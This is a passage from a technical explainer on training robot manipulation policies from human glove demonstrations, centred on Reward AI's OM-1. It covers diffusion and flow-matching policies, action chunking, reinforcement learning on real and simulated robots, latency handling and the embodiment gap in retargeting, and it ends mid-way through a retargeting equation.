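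Finger gloves measure how the fingers bend and spread, but many can't locate the hand in the room. MANUS gloves track the fingers with sensors that measure a transmitter's electromagnetic field. The field weakens quickly with distance, but the distances involved are short. *TacOT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) paired a MANUS glove with a Vive tracker, using the glove to record the shape of the hand and the tracker to record the path of the wrist. The Omnibody Hand's combination appears to track the wrist without base stations, though a separate magnetic transmitter would still be extra equipment.

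MIT researchers have tracked the hand without a glove. *Hand Tracking Using Wearable Wrist Imaging* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a wristband that takes ultrasound images of the muscles and tendons in the wrist. A machine-learning model uses the images to estimate the hand's position in 22 degrees of freedom, the separate ways the fingers and thumb can bend or angle. According to MIT News' *Wristband enables wearers to control a robotic hand with their own movements*, the researchers trained the model by filming volunteers' hands with several cameras and matching the hand positions to the ultrasound images.

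Eight volunteers with hands of different sizes tested the wristband. They signed all 26 letters of American Sign Language and held objects such as scissors and a tennis ball. The wristband's delay was about 120 milliseconds. A fingertip moving at 0.2 m/s would travel 24 mm in that time, which matters more for live control of a robot than for recorded demonstrations. If the delay is constant, software can correct a recording by shifting the finger data 120 ms earlier.

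The wristband leaves the fingers bare, so it avoids the changes in grip and friction that a glove can cause. It may need calibration for each wearer, which The Next Web lists as an open question. In *Virtual reality interactions via a user-generic ultrasound human-machine interface*, Sgambato, Hodossy and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large set of recordings from a similar armband, aiming to make one system work for different users. The MIT wristband's 22 measurements describe only the shape of the hand, so to record someone plugging in a cable, it would still need a wrist tracker and a way to measure force at the fingertips.

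## How the OM-1 model turns demonstrations into actions

Darth Sahara and Дорошенко both report that OM-1 turns images, touch signals, the distance between the fingers and the path of the hand into commands for direction, speed, force and the timing of key events such as a grasp.

*Reward AI发布OM-1，仅从人类数据学习直接操控机器人* (元气补给占, 2026), a self-published column on the Chinese portal Sina, describes the glove as having seven degrees of freedom. These could be three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the distance between two fingers. If so, OM-1 may treat the hand much like a two-jaw gripper, which would make movements easier to transfer to simple robots but would leave out much of what the other fingers do.

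Reward AI has not published OM-1's architecture, size or pretraining data, or the units and format of its outputs. The mathematics below describes standard methods for robot policies, which OM-1 may or may not use.

### What each output adds

The simplest way to instruct a robot to put a peg 10 mm across into a hole 10.1 mm across is to give it a list of positions, one for each moment, copied from the path of a person's hand. This can work well until the peg touches the rim.

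The listed positions depend on where the hole was during the recording, so they're wrong if someone moves the part by 3 mm. A direction such as "along the axis of the hole" stays correct wherever the part is, as long as the model can locate the hole. Specifying the speed adds less information, since positions at known times already imply it, but it helps when the robot falls behind. A robot following a timed list speeds up to get back on schedule and may hit the rim harder than the person did, while one following a commanded speed of 10 mm/s keeps to that speed and arrives late.

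Force matters from the moment of contact. A robot that follows positions behaves roughly like a spring stretched between its hand's actual position and the listed one. If the stiffness is 5 newtons per millimetre and the peg catches on the rim while the listed position moves 4 mm deeper, the robot pushes with 20 newtons, even if the person never pushed that hard. Commanding a force of 6 newtons instead avoids this. When the peg reaches the bottom of the hole, its position stops changing, and only the force shows whether the person is still pressing on it.

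Then the fingers have to let go of the peg. In a list of finger positions, the release appears as a gap between them that widens over perhaps 0.2 seconds, just before the hand rises. A gripper that needs 0.5 seconds to open would still be holding the peg when the arm lifted, and would pull it out. If the model outputs the release as an event, the software can keep the arm still until the gripper has opened. Humanoid had a similar problem when it ran its policies faster than the demonstrations. The arms began to retract before the grippers had closed.

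The glove can supply training targets for all of these outputs, but the developers still have to decide how many newtons of force error should count as much as a speed error of 1 mm/s. A model trained with too little weight on force could follow the path accurately and still press far too hard.

### When two good paths average to a bad one

In its simple form, behavioral cloning minimizes the average of ‖π_θ(o) − a‖², the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues call policies trained this way regression policies in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). A regression policy outputs one action for each observation, and the action that minimizes the squared error is the average of the actions recorded for that observation.

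Suppose a post stands between the robot and the hole. In half the demonstrations the person carries the peg past it 10 cm to the left (a = −10), and in the other half 10 cm to the right (a = +10). A policy that predicts x then has an average loss of

½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

The loss is smallest at x = 0, where the path runs straight into the post. That path has a loss of 100, while either safe path has a loss of 200. An uneven split doesn't help much. If 70% of the demonstrations go left, the best prediction is x = −4, and that path still hits a post more than 8 cm wide.

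*Hyper-DP3* (2026) notes that this kind of averaging can make a robot's behaviour unsafe. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use generative policies. These policies learn the whole range of recorded actions and generate one of them.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted a method from image generation. During training, the program takes a recorded action a and adds random noise ε, whose strength depends on a randomly chosen level k. A network ε_θ then predicts the noise, and the loss is

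‖ε − ε_θ(o, a + ε, k)‖²

To produce an action, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time:

a^(k−1) = α(a^(k) − γε_θ(o, a^(k), k) + η)

The constants α and γ control the size of each step, and η is a small amount of fresh noise. The last step produces the action, a^(0).

This loss is also a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but mainly over the recorded actions that could plausibly have produced the noisy value it receives. In the post's example, the best guess at the original action is 10·tanh(10y/s²), where y is the noisy value and s is the standard deviation of the noise. For y = 3 and heavy noise (s = 20), the guess is 0.75, close to the middle. With lighter noise (s = 5), it is 8.3. The early steps therefore barely favour either side, and the later ones move the action strongly towards one.

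Chi and colleagues used 136 demonstrations to train a real robot to push a T-shaped block into place. Their policy succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% for the better of two older methods. The repeated steps take time, but the team trained with 100 noise levels and used only 10 steps on the robot. Those 10 steps took about 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

Flow matching reaches a similar result by a more direct route. The training program draws a random starting point z and mixes it with a recorded action to get x_s = (1 − s)z + sa, where s runs from 0 to 1. A network b_θ learns the velocity that leads from z to a by minimizing

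‖b_θ(x_s, s, o) − (a − z)‖²

To produce an action, the program draws a new z and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. Pan and colleagues used nine steps. In the post's example, starting points right of centre end at +10 and those left of centre end at −10. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) gives π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, as an example of a flow-matching model.

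The averaging problem is mathematically certain but may be uncommon in practice. Pan and colleagues compared regression with flow matching on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs. Flow matching was clearly better on only a few tasks, mostly high-precision ones such as insertion.

Pan and colleagues also looked for signs that the policies had learned separate paths. When a robot could push the T-shaped block equally well from the left or the right, their policy always chose the same side, whereas Chi and colleagues had found that their own policy chose each side about equally often. On a tool-hanging task, Pan and colleagues averaged 64 generated actions at a time, which should make a policy that has learned two separate paths fail, but success fell only from 80% to 76%. One likely reason is that the observation usually determines which path to take. A hand that starts slightly to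 the left of a post tends to go left, so the two paths rarely begin from exactly the same image.

Pan and colleagues instead credit the combination of adding noise during training and refining each action repeatedly, which they found keeps actions plausible even when an observation is unfamiliar. A simpler policy with two refinement steps did about as well as flow matching.

The researchers' evidence doesn't entirely rule out variety in the demonstrations as a reason for flow matching's advantage, though. On the tool-hanging task, flow matching succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. When the researchers replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap narrowed to 72% against 64%. Either explanation is a reason to prefer a method that refines its actions to plain regression for fitting a peg into a tight hole.

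### Action chunks

An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that a policy predicts in one step from a single observation. A chunk of length H contains the actions a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}. The robot carries out some or all of these actions before the policy predicts again.

Chunks help at the post because a policy that chose again at every moment could pick left, then right, then left. They also help with pauses. People often stop before pushing a peg in to check that it's straight. During the pause the picture hardly changes and the recorded action is to stay still, so a policy that predicts one action at a time can learn to stay still indefinitely. Chi and colleagues saw older policies get stuck this way. A chunk that extends past the pause also includes the push.

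Longer chunks make the robot slower to react. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out 8 actions before predicting again worked best on most of their tasks. At 10 actions a second, that takes 0.8 seconds. If a peg moving at 10 mm/s catches on the rim after 0.1 seconds, the robot follows outdated actions for another 0.7 seconds, or 7 mm of intended travel. The control layer would have to limit the force in the meantime.

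Humanoid's models normally predict 2 seconds of movement, or 60 actions at 30 a second, but the robot carries out only the first 6 actions (200 milliseconds) before switching to a new chunk. The rest are a reserve in case the next prediction arrives late. The policy also receives the actions that the robot will carry out while the computer prepares the next chunk, and learns to continue smoothly from them. Darth Sahara reports that OM-1's control layer smooths the transitions between successive predictions, so OM-1 may use chunks too.

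### How small errors grow

Behavioral cloning measures a policy's errors only in situations that occurred in the demonstrations. When the robot is working, its own actions affect which situations come next. If the peg drifts 2 mm out of line, the camera may show it at an angle that wasn't in any demonstration. The next action is then partly a guess and may push the peg further off.

Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability p at each step while the situation still resembles the demonstrations. In the worst case, it never recovers and every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then produces T − t + 1 wrong steps, so the expected total is at most

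p(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = pT(T + 1)/2

This limit grows with the square of the task's length. If p is 0.1%, the limit is about 5 wrong steps for a 100-step task and about 20 for a 200-step task. If each mistake affected only its own step, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2. Many real tasks are more forgiving than the worst case. For example, a hole with a bevelled rim guides a slightly misplaced peg back into line.

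Whether a model outputs velocities or positions also matters. If every commanded velocity is off by 1 mm/s in the same direction, the hand is 5 mm off after 5 seconds, while a constant 1 mm error in commanded position stays 1 mm. Chi and colleagues found that their policies consistently did better with positions, and suspected that accumulating errors were one reason. OM-1's direction and speed outputs look more like velocities, so it probably depends heavily on fresh images and touch signals to correct drift.

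Glove recordings include human slips, such as catching the peg on the rim, backing off and trying again, and a policy can learn from the recovery. But they contain none of the robot's own mistakes. A robot's joints have play, its motors lag behind commands, and its gripper pads may slip where skin would hold. When an operator steers a robot remotely, the recording captures these faults and the operator's corrections. A developer using glove data could let the robot try the task and record a person correcting it, but this would require the robot time that the glove is meant to save.

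Reward AI's demonstrations suggest that OM-1 can recover from at least some problems. The column 元气补给占 reports that OM-1 tries again after an outside disturbance, uses one arm to make up for another's mistake when several work together, and stops when its surroundings change too much. The column calls these behaviours spontaneous, and a retry needs no special mechanism. For example, one task in the company's video is unplugging a network cable, which requires pressing the clip precisely. If the cable stays in, the scene looks much as it did before the attempt, so the policy is likely to predict the same action again. Stopping may be more valuable because it keeps one error from leading to more, but the column doesn't explain what triggers it or give figures for how often OM-1 recovers.

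### Practising the task on a robot

Reinforcement learning can fill the gap by letting the robot learn from its own mistakes. In *KinetIQ Ascend*, Humanoid argues that a policy trained only by imitation can't become faster or better than its demonstrators, and never learns the consequences of failure. The company wants 99.9% success in factories and warehouses. The limit on speed may matter less for a glove, because people can work at their natural pace while wearing one, but the lack of robot failures in the data matters just as much.

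Humanoid starts with a flow-matching policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations, then runs it on real robots around the clock. The policy receives a reward for completing the task and a penalty for easily detected errors, such as a missed grasp. Later rewards count for less, which favors speed without a separate reward for it. With a discount of 1% per step, for example, a success worth 1 at the start is worth 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200.

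The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It uses a second network, called the critic, to predict how well an attempt will go. Let A be how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted, and let r be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A)

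The clip function keeps r between 1 − c and 1 + c, where c is a small number. This removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in one update, so a few lucky attempts can't transform it.

PPO uses the probability of each action, which is impractical to calculate exactly for a flow-matching policy. Humanoid therefore adds random noise at one randomly chosen step of the flow. The noise follows a known bell curve, so the program can calculate the probability easily. The noise also makes the robot try slightly different movements, some of which work better.

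Trying new movements can damage the robot. When the force at the wrist exceeds a safe limit, the software stops the robot and replays its recent commands in reverse to pull the arm back. The stop also ends the attempt, and the robots triggered it less often as training went on. A policy could learn in the same way to avoid forcing a jammed peg. It learns this less well from demonstrations, because people seldom push hard enough to cause damage.

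Humanoid also used practice to make the robots faster. In one run, it raised the playback speed from 60 to 75 frames a second, and the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. Practice restored the reward, and the company then repeated the process at 90 frames a second.

About a tenth of attempts used a frozen earlier policy for comparison. This proved important in one run, in which the reward rose from around 0.6 to 0.75. The frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so a change in conditions had caused the apparent improvement. The company measured the following results against a comparison policy running over the same period:

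| Task | Practice | Success rate | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings |
| Handing a bottle to a person | About 3 days | 80% to 98% of attempts | Up 85% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 78% to 99% of attempts | 122 to 279 totes |

These are large gains for a few days of practice. But going from 98% to 99.9% success would mean cutting failures by another factor of 20, and none of the tasks involves a tight fit. Practising only with bottles also improved the robot's handling of other objects, and it handed over 40% more snack cans and 13% more soft bags per hour.

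For Reward AI, this approach would require days of robot time on top of half an hour with the glove. The policy would also adapt to the quirks of the robot it practised on, which could make it less suitable for other robots.

Simulation could save much of the time needed on real robots. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow language models by combining large-scale imitation with reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation. Humanoid develops its methods in simulation but trains on real robots, partly because it's hard to simulate contact accurately for many different objects, and contact is the difficult part of fitting a peg into a tight hole.

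### Broader demonstrations and touch

Besides practice, quick recovery from mistakes can limit compounding errors. The total number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length only if the policy never recovers. If it always recovers within m steps, each mistake produces at most m wrong steps, and the expected total is at most pTm. For p = 0.1%, T = 100 and m = 5, that limit is 0.5 wrong steps, compared with about 5 in the worst case.

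A person wearing a glove can deliberately record recoveries, such as starting with the peg tilted, off to one side or already caught on the rim, and then correcting it. They only need to start from a situation similar to the robot's, such as a peg resting 1 mm off centre, and don't have to repeat the mistake that caused it. However, it's difficult to predict every situation a robot will get into.

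Touch can reveal a mistake sooner than a camera can. A peg resting on the rim of a hole and one that has just entered it may look almost identical on camera, but the peg on the rim resists a push much more. In *OSMO*'s wiping test, touch data eliminated failures caused by pressing too lightly or losing hold of the sponge. However, if the robot's fingertips are much softer than the person's, even a correct grip may produce touch readings that no demonstration contains.

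Generalist has gone furthest in training on broad demonstrations, with more than half a million hours of physical interaction data. The Robot Report notes that earlier general-purpose robot models with success rates above 90% relied on enormous teleoperation datasets, whereas Generalist trained its base model without robot data. But Generalist also used reinforcement learning to improve GEN-1 on individual tasks, so its results don't show that demonstrations alone are enough. *Beyond Noise Steering* notes that models trained on large sets of demonstrations still need adapting when the robot's surroundings differ from the training data.

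It therefore seems likely that broad demonstrations can prevent many mistakes and that practice is still useful for those that come from a particular robot. Reward AI uses reinforcement learning, but Darth Sahara reports it only for the control layer.

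## The control layer that carries out the commands

OM-1 specifies what should happen, such as moving a network plug towards its socket at 10 mm/s and then pressing with 6 newtons. The control layer that Darth Sahara describes calculates the motor commands, at a faster rate than OM-1 runs. It also has to handle delay, disturbances and the way the robot's joints and motors respond to commands.

This division makes sense because the two jobs need different information. OM-1 has to find the socket in camera images, which takes a large and fairly slow network. The control layer probably needs only joint angles and forces, which a small network can process quickly.

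Reward AI has not published the control layer's frequency, inputs, reward or simulator, or whether each robot has its own layer. The closest published system may be *HuMI* (Nai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which was built for a humanoid robot. People recorded the demonstrations with handheld grippers and body trackers, without a robot. A diffusion policy predicts paths for the robot's hands and pelvis 5 times a second, and a controller trained in simulation turns them into joint commands 50 times a second.

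The higher frequency matters most when something unexpected happens. Suppose a plug moving at 10 millimetres per second catches on the rim of the socket, and the robot's stiffness is 5 newtons per millimetre. If nothing responds for 150 milliseconds, the commanded position moves another 1.5 millimetres and the force rises by 7.5 newtons. A controller that checks the force every 20 milliseconds can react after a rise of about 1 newton.

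### Learning to follow commands

Reward AI trained the layer by reinforcement learning in simulation, which requires a state, an action and a reward. For the plug, the state s_t could contain the robot's joint angles and speeds, the force at its fingertips, its previous action and the latest commands from OM-1. The action u_t could be a target angle for each joint. *UMI on Legs* (2024) used a similar state for a legged robot with an arm. The robot's controller received the positions and speeds of 18 joints, the body's orientation and rotation speed, the previous action and the path the policy had predicted for the hand.

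A simple reward for following both motion and force would be

r_t = exp(−‖v − v\*‖²/σ_v²) + exp(−(F − F\*)²/σ_F²) − λ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖²

Here v and F are the actual velocity and force, and v\* and F\* are the commanded ones. The constants σ_v and σ_F set how quickly the reward falls as error grows, and λ sets the penalty for jerky commands. If F\* is 6 newtons and σ_F is 2 newtons, pressing with exactly 6 newtons earns 1 point from the force term. Pressing with 8 newtons earns 0.37, and pressing with 12 earns almost nothing.

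The speed and force goals conflict once the plug reaches the back of the socket, because the robot can't keep moving at 10 mm/s while pressing with 6 newtons. So during contact, the reward should count force in the direction of the push and motion in the other directions.

The controller starts with almost random movements. The training program runs many simulated robots at once and makes an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected. One algorithm that does this is PPO, which Humanoid used on real robots. Ten thousand simulated robots running at normal speed get 10,000 hours of practice in an hour, and jamming a plug doesn't damage any hardware.

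*UMI on Legs* points out that developers can train a controller to follow hand paths without simulating the task. The simulator needs the robot and some recorded paths, but not the objects the robot will handle, such as shirts or bottles. This could explain how one control layer can serve tasks that OM-1 learns later. Training the controller to follow force commands is harder because the robot needs something to push against. Reward AI's simulator therefore presumably includes some kind of contact.

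Following a path accurately is still difficult for a humanoid. Nai and colleagues note that even the best controllers often miss by 4 to 6 cm. Simply requiring more accuracy from the hands made their robot less stable, so they made the tolerance depend on the commanded speed. A 20 mm error scores exp(−20²/50²) = 0.85 with a 50 mm tolerance, which might suit a fast reach, but only 0.37 with a 20 mm tolerance, which might suit a slow grasp.

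They also varied the speed of the recorded paths during training, which gave the controller time to correct small errors in the slower parts. The robot drew a sword from its scabbard in 17 of 20 trials with this variation and in 5 of 10 without it. The average hand error was 15.7 mm with the variation and 21.2 mm without. Even the smaller error is more than the width of a network plug, though an arm bolted to a table should be much more accurate than a robot that has to balance.

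### Random variation in training

A controller can do well in simulation by exploiting details that are wrong. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describes the problem with two equations:

x_{t+1} = f_sim(x_t, u_t, e) in the simulator

x_{t+1} = f_real(x_t, u_t) in reality

The state x_t and action u_t lead to the next state, and e contains the simulator's settings, such as mass. Developers rarely know the correct settings exactly, and no settings make the two functions identical.

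Suppose a controller has learned to move an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg, but the real arm and its load come to 2.5 kg. To accelerate at 2 m/s², the controller applies 4 newtons and gets only 1.6 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the hand has moved 8 mm instead of 10 mm. Feedback from the joints will correct some of this error, but the hand will still arrive late and may then overshoot.

The usual remedy is to draw new settings at random for each practice attempt. A developer might vary the mass from 1.5 to 3 kg, the coefficient of friction from 0.3 to 1 and the delay of the motors from 5 to 40 milliseconds. Training then maximizes the average total reward over all these variations:

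E_e[Σ γ^t r_t]

The factor γ, slightly less than 1, discounts later rewards. A controller that works only with a 2 kg arm scores badly on this average. A controller that receives a short history of its actions and their effects can do better because it can use that history to estimate the arm's mass. If the arm responds slowly, for example, it is probably heavy.

The simulator has exact values for mass and friction, and training can use them even though the real robot won't have them. A lecture from Stanford (2026) describes a method in which a teacher policy learns by PPO using details such as contact, friction and disturbances. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensor history. Another method gives the extra information only to the critic. The lecture's example is FALCON, a humanoid controller that receives its current joint and motion readings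 plus those from four earlier steps. Its critic also receives the force on the hand.

OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) showed early on that a simulator doesn't have to be exact. OpenAI trained a robot hand called Dactyl entirely in simulation, and it could then manipulate real objects. But randomly varying the simulator's physics only helps if the variation covers the conditions the real robot will operate in. If the ranges are very wide, a controller trained to handle every possible mass and delay may become slow and cautious with all of them.

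### What happens while the model computes

A robot's hand keeps moving while OM-1 works on its next prediction. If the delay is 150 milliseconds and the hand moves at 0.5 m/s, it travels

0.5 m/s × 0.15 s = 75 mm

before the answer arrives. Suppose the new action chunk tells the hand to continue for 100 mm and then slow down for the socket. If the robot starts the chunk from the beginning, it slows down 75 mm too late and probably hits the rack.

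The robot can instead skip the part of the chunk that is already out of date. At 50 actions a second, that is seven or eight actions. This works only if the system has an accurate estimate of the total delay, which includes the camera, the model's computation, the network connection and the motor command. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) therefore distinguishes the true delay from the controller's estimate of it. When the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, an estimate that is wrong by 20 milliseconds leaves a position error of 10 mm.

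Delay causes a much smaller position error when the hand moves slowly. At 10 mm/s, the hand travels only 1.5 mm in 150 milliseconds. The fast reach towards the socket therefore depends on good delay compensation, while the slow insertion depends more on how quickly the control layer reacts to force.

Skipping old actions also doesn't tell the model where the robot will be when the new actions begin. According to *VLASH* (2025), a chunk computed from an old robot state can cause unstable movement when the robot carries it out from a different state. The paper's method accounts for the robot's future state, so in the example it would plan from a hand position 75 mm closer to the socket.

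### Joining one prediction to the next

Stopping to wait for the next actions is the safest way to avoid a bad join, but a robot that carries out half a second of actions and then waits 150 milliseconds is motionless 23% of the time. The stops also make the robot move jerkily, so the model's input includes motion that wasn't in its training data.

If the robot keeps moving and switches as soon as the next chunk is ready, the two may not meet. A 10 mm difference between their positions, crossed in one 20-millisecond step, requires an extra 500 mm/s of speed. A control layer could blend them gradually:

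p = (1 − w)p_old + w·p_new

If w rises evenly from 0 to 1 over five steps, the extra speed falls to 100 mm/s. Blending works when the chunks broadly agree. If the old chunk goes left around a post and the new one goes right, the blended path can run straight into the post.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) avoids this by changing how the policy generates the new chunk. Its method, real-time chunking, starts computing the new chunk while the robot is still carrying out the old one. The robot will finish some of the old actions before the new chunk is ready, so the program keeps those fixed and generates a continuation that fits them, much like filling in a missing part of a photograph.

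The program also steers the new chunk towards the rest of the old one, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0. For a chunk of H actions, a delay of d steps and s steps between predictions, the weight of action i in the overlap after the fixed part is

W_i = c_i(e^{c_i} − 1)/(e − 1), where c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, actions 0 to 5 have a weight of 1. The weight then falls to 0.88 for action 6, 0.19 for action 15 and almost 0 for action 24. The robot therefore carries out its immediate movement as planned but can still revise later ones.

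Black and colleagues tested this on a robot with two arms, using 480 trials that took 28 hours of robot time. One of the six tasks was plugging both ends of a network cable into a server rack. The model needed 97 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 76 without the new method, and the network connection added another 10 to 20. The researchers then added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds:

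| Method | Effect of the added delay |
|---|---|
| Wait for each new chunk | Output fell steadily as the delay grew |
| Average overlapping chunks | The robot shook so much that its safety stop triggered |
| Real-time chunking | No measurable loss of output |

Even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, the method was faster than waiting, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes and retried less often. The method had a large advantage in lighting a candle with a match, the only task that didn't allow retries.

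Reward AI's control layer may instead join chunks after OM-1 has produced them. Each new chunk can start from the hand's planned position or from its actual position, which usually lags a little behind. Starting from the actual position can briefly pull the hand backwards. Nai and colleagues' robot threw a toy into a container in 15 of 20 trials when chunks started from the planned position, but in only 4 of 10 when they started from the actual position, because the reversals slowed the swing. If a plug jams, however, the planned position keeps moving away from the actual one, so the layer also needs a limit on force.

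A smooth robot can still be slow to react, as *FASTER* (2026) emphasizes. Suppose OM-1 takes a new image every 200 milliseconds and needs 150 milliseconds to process it. If someone moves the socket just after OM-1 takes an image, the first action that reflects the change comes 350 milliseconds later. A control layer without a camera can't shorten this delay, although it can respond immediately to a bump that it detects through the joints.

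### Where the control layer fails

**Inaccurate contact physics** in the simulator is probably the hardest problem. If a simulated socket gives way by 1 mm under 5 newtons but the real one needs 50, pushing 0.5 mm too far produces 25 newtons instead of 2.5. Randomly varying the stiffness in simulation can cover uncertainty about its value, but the controller can't learn about the click of a latch or the pull of a stiff cable if the simulator leaves them out.

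Simulation has worked better for walking. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result to a real one without changes, but that the approach works less well for many other tasks. The blog post *Fifty Failures a Day* says that robots trained in simulation tend to fail at contact. Walking involves contact too, but the ground is usually large and fairly flat, whereas a plug can touch its socket along several small edges at once.

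**Commands beyond the robot's abilities** can also cause failures. A person might move a hand 30 cm in 0.3 seconds, but a robot arm limited to 0.25 m/s needs 1.2 seconds. The control layer can follow the same path more slowly, which works for plugging in a cable but not for throwing, because an object released at half the speed travels only about a quarter as far on level ground.

Some human movements are impossible for a robot at any speed. The humanoid that Nai and colleagues used is about 130 cm tall, and 14 of 20 kneeling demonstrations recorded without guidance included positions that it couldn't reach or that made it collide with itself. A policy trained on such demonstrations succeeded in 1 of 10 trials. When people could watch a virtual robot copy them as they recorded, they adjusted their movements, and the policy trained on those demonstrations succeeded in 17 of 20 trials.

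A good control layer doesn't correct **wrong decisions by OM-1**. If the model chooses the neighbouring socket, better control only puts the plug into the wrong socket more accurately. The sample reward above has the same limitation, because it rewards following the command but doesn't measure whether the right cable ends up in the right socket. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) makes a similar point about delay, noting that a robot that never pauses finishes faster but doesn't necessarily succeed.

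### Vedder's case for more reinforcement learning

Developers could correct wrong decisions by applying reinforcement learning to the model that makes them. Vedder argues that robotics will have to do this, citing the history of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate huge amounts of web text, and later smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples. The models still gave confident wrong answers and then based later output on their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning reduced these problems because it scored whole attempts by their results, and it now accounts for most of the computing power used in training.

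Vedder thinks robot models have similar trouble with reliability. Laboratories often have people correct a robot while it works, then add the corrections to the training data, a method called DAgger. He thinks repeating this for every new task is unworkable. He expects developers to copy real situations into a conventional physics simulator, let the model practise there, and return it to the real robot. Large-scale imitation would still come first. He cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which trained on first-person recordings of people and on teleoperation data, and can control robots in basic tasks without further training.

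Reward AI uses both methods, but it uses reinforcement learning only for following commands. Vedder's plan would also require a simulation of the task, including the socket, the latch and the cable, and a way to check whether the plug is fully in. The plan would lose the convenience that *UMI on Legs* describes, and errors in simulated contact would be more serious.

The comparison with language models is persuasive about the limits of imitation but weaker on simulation, because a simulated plug only approximates a real one, whereas a maths problem is the same in training as in use. Humanoid avoids the approximation by practising on real robots, and says performance improves predictably with more robot time. But robot time is expensive, so better simulators remain attractive. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes an attempt to build them by turning one real task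 into many simulated versions for training and testing.

### What a new robot still needs

元气补给占 and Дорошенко report that a new robot needs no retraining, by which they mean that OM-1 does not need to be retrained. The control layer still has to fit each robot's dynamics, even if all the training happens in simulation.

An arm bolted to a heavy table can push a plug with 20 newtons without moving its base, but a 35 kg humanoid pushing equally hard at a height of 1 metre has to shift its weight about 6 cm forwards (20 N × 1 m ÷ 343 N = 0.058 m) or step to keep its balance. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a controller meant to handle this, which follows the commanded hand motion and takes steps when necessary.

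For a new robot, engineers therefore need an accurate description of its shape, masses, joint limits and motors. They must put this into the simulator, then train a control layer or check that an existing one works. They must also measure the real delays, set limits on force and speed, and test the result on the robot. A controller trained on many different simulated bodies could reduce this work, but Nai and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and tested on only one type of humanoid.

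The amount of computing this step needs may be falling quickly. 钛媒体's *单卡3小时干翻128张卡7天* reported in November 2026 that SuperMimic, a method for controlling humanoids, outperformed the previous best after 3 hours of training on one graphics processor. The older method used 128 processors for 7 days, or about 21,500 processor-hours. The engineering may take longer than the training. *From Simulation to Reality*, a dissertation on moving robot skills out of simulators, describes transfer across six robot platforms within weeks. A factory with a control layer already fitted to its robot could add a task with half an hour of glove recordings, but one that buys an unfamiliar robot should probably allow for some of that engineering time first.

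## Carrying a skill from a human hand to different robots

Even a perfect control layer only helps if the commands suit the robot's hand. When a person screws in a light bulb, the thumb and two fingers roll the bulb, open, move back and grip it again, while the wrist barely turns. A robot hand with five fingers might be able to copy this. A gripper with two flat jaws can't roll a bulb between them, so the robot has to turn its wrist instead, and the recording contains no example of that.

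### The four parts of the embodiment gap

The gap between a hand and a robot includes differences in geometry, appearance, sensing, and strength and speed.

Geometry covers the number and length of the fingers, how they bend and the reach of the arm. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* describes a robot hand with 16 actuated joints, while a simple gripper needs only one motor. Even when the joints correspond, a difference in size can make a copied grip fail. If a robot hand has human proportions but is 20% larger, copying the joint angles of someone holding a bulb 60 mm wide leaves a 72 mm gap between its thumb and fingertips, so it doesn't touch the bulb. A person can also lean over to line a bulb up with its socket, whereas an arm bolted to a table may only reach the socket at an angle that jams the thread.

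The difference in appearance arises because the training images show a human hand, perhaps in a glove, around the bulb, while images of the robot working alone show metal or plastic fingers. A policy may have learned to start turning when gloved fingers surround the bulb, and may not respond the same way to a gripper. *OSMO* reduces this problem by putting the same glove on the person and the robot, which also avoids editing the hand out of the images.

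A robot senses touch differently from the glove when it has fewer sensors or has them in other places. When the wearer screws in a light bulb, their fingertips feel more sideways force as it tightens. A robot whose sensors measure only direct pressure would miss most of that change.

A robot hand's strength and speed limit what it can do, whatever its shape. Honda's hand can sustain 50 newtons at a fingertip, which is plenty for a bulb, but its joints turn at no more than 180 degrees per second in continuous use. Bending a finger joint by 90 degrees therefore takes at least half a second, and a person can do it much faster. In the TacOT experiments, Li and colleagues allowed for the difference in speed by stretching each 32-frame piece of human movement to 64 steps. At 30 frames a second, about 1.1 seconds of human movement became 2.1 seconds of robot movement.

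Slowing a movement also changes the forces it needs. Lifting a 300 g cup with an acceleration of 4 m/s² takes 1.2 newtons in addition to the 3 newtons that support its weight. At half the speed, the acceleration is a quarter as large and the extra force is 0.3 newtons, so a force copied from the recording is slightly too high.

### How retargeting can lose the grip

Retargeting, or converting human motion into robot motion, usually works by matching the fingertips, since they do most of the touching. Let p_i be the recorded position of human fingertip i, q the robot's joint angles, and f_i(q) the position of the robot's fingertip i at those angles, which follows from the lengths of its finger segments. For each moment of the recording, a program finds

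q\* = arg min Σ_i ‖f_i(q) − p_i‖², with q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

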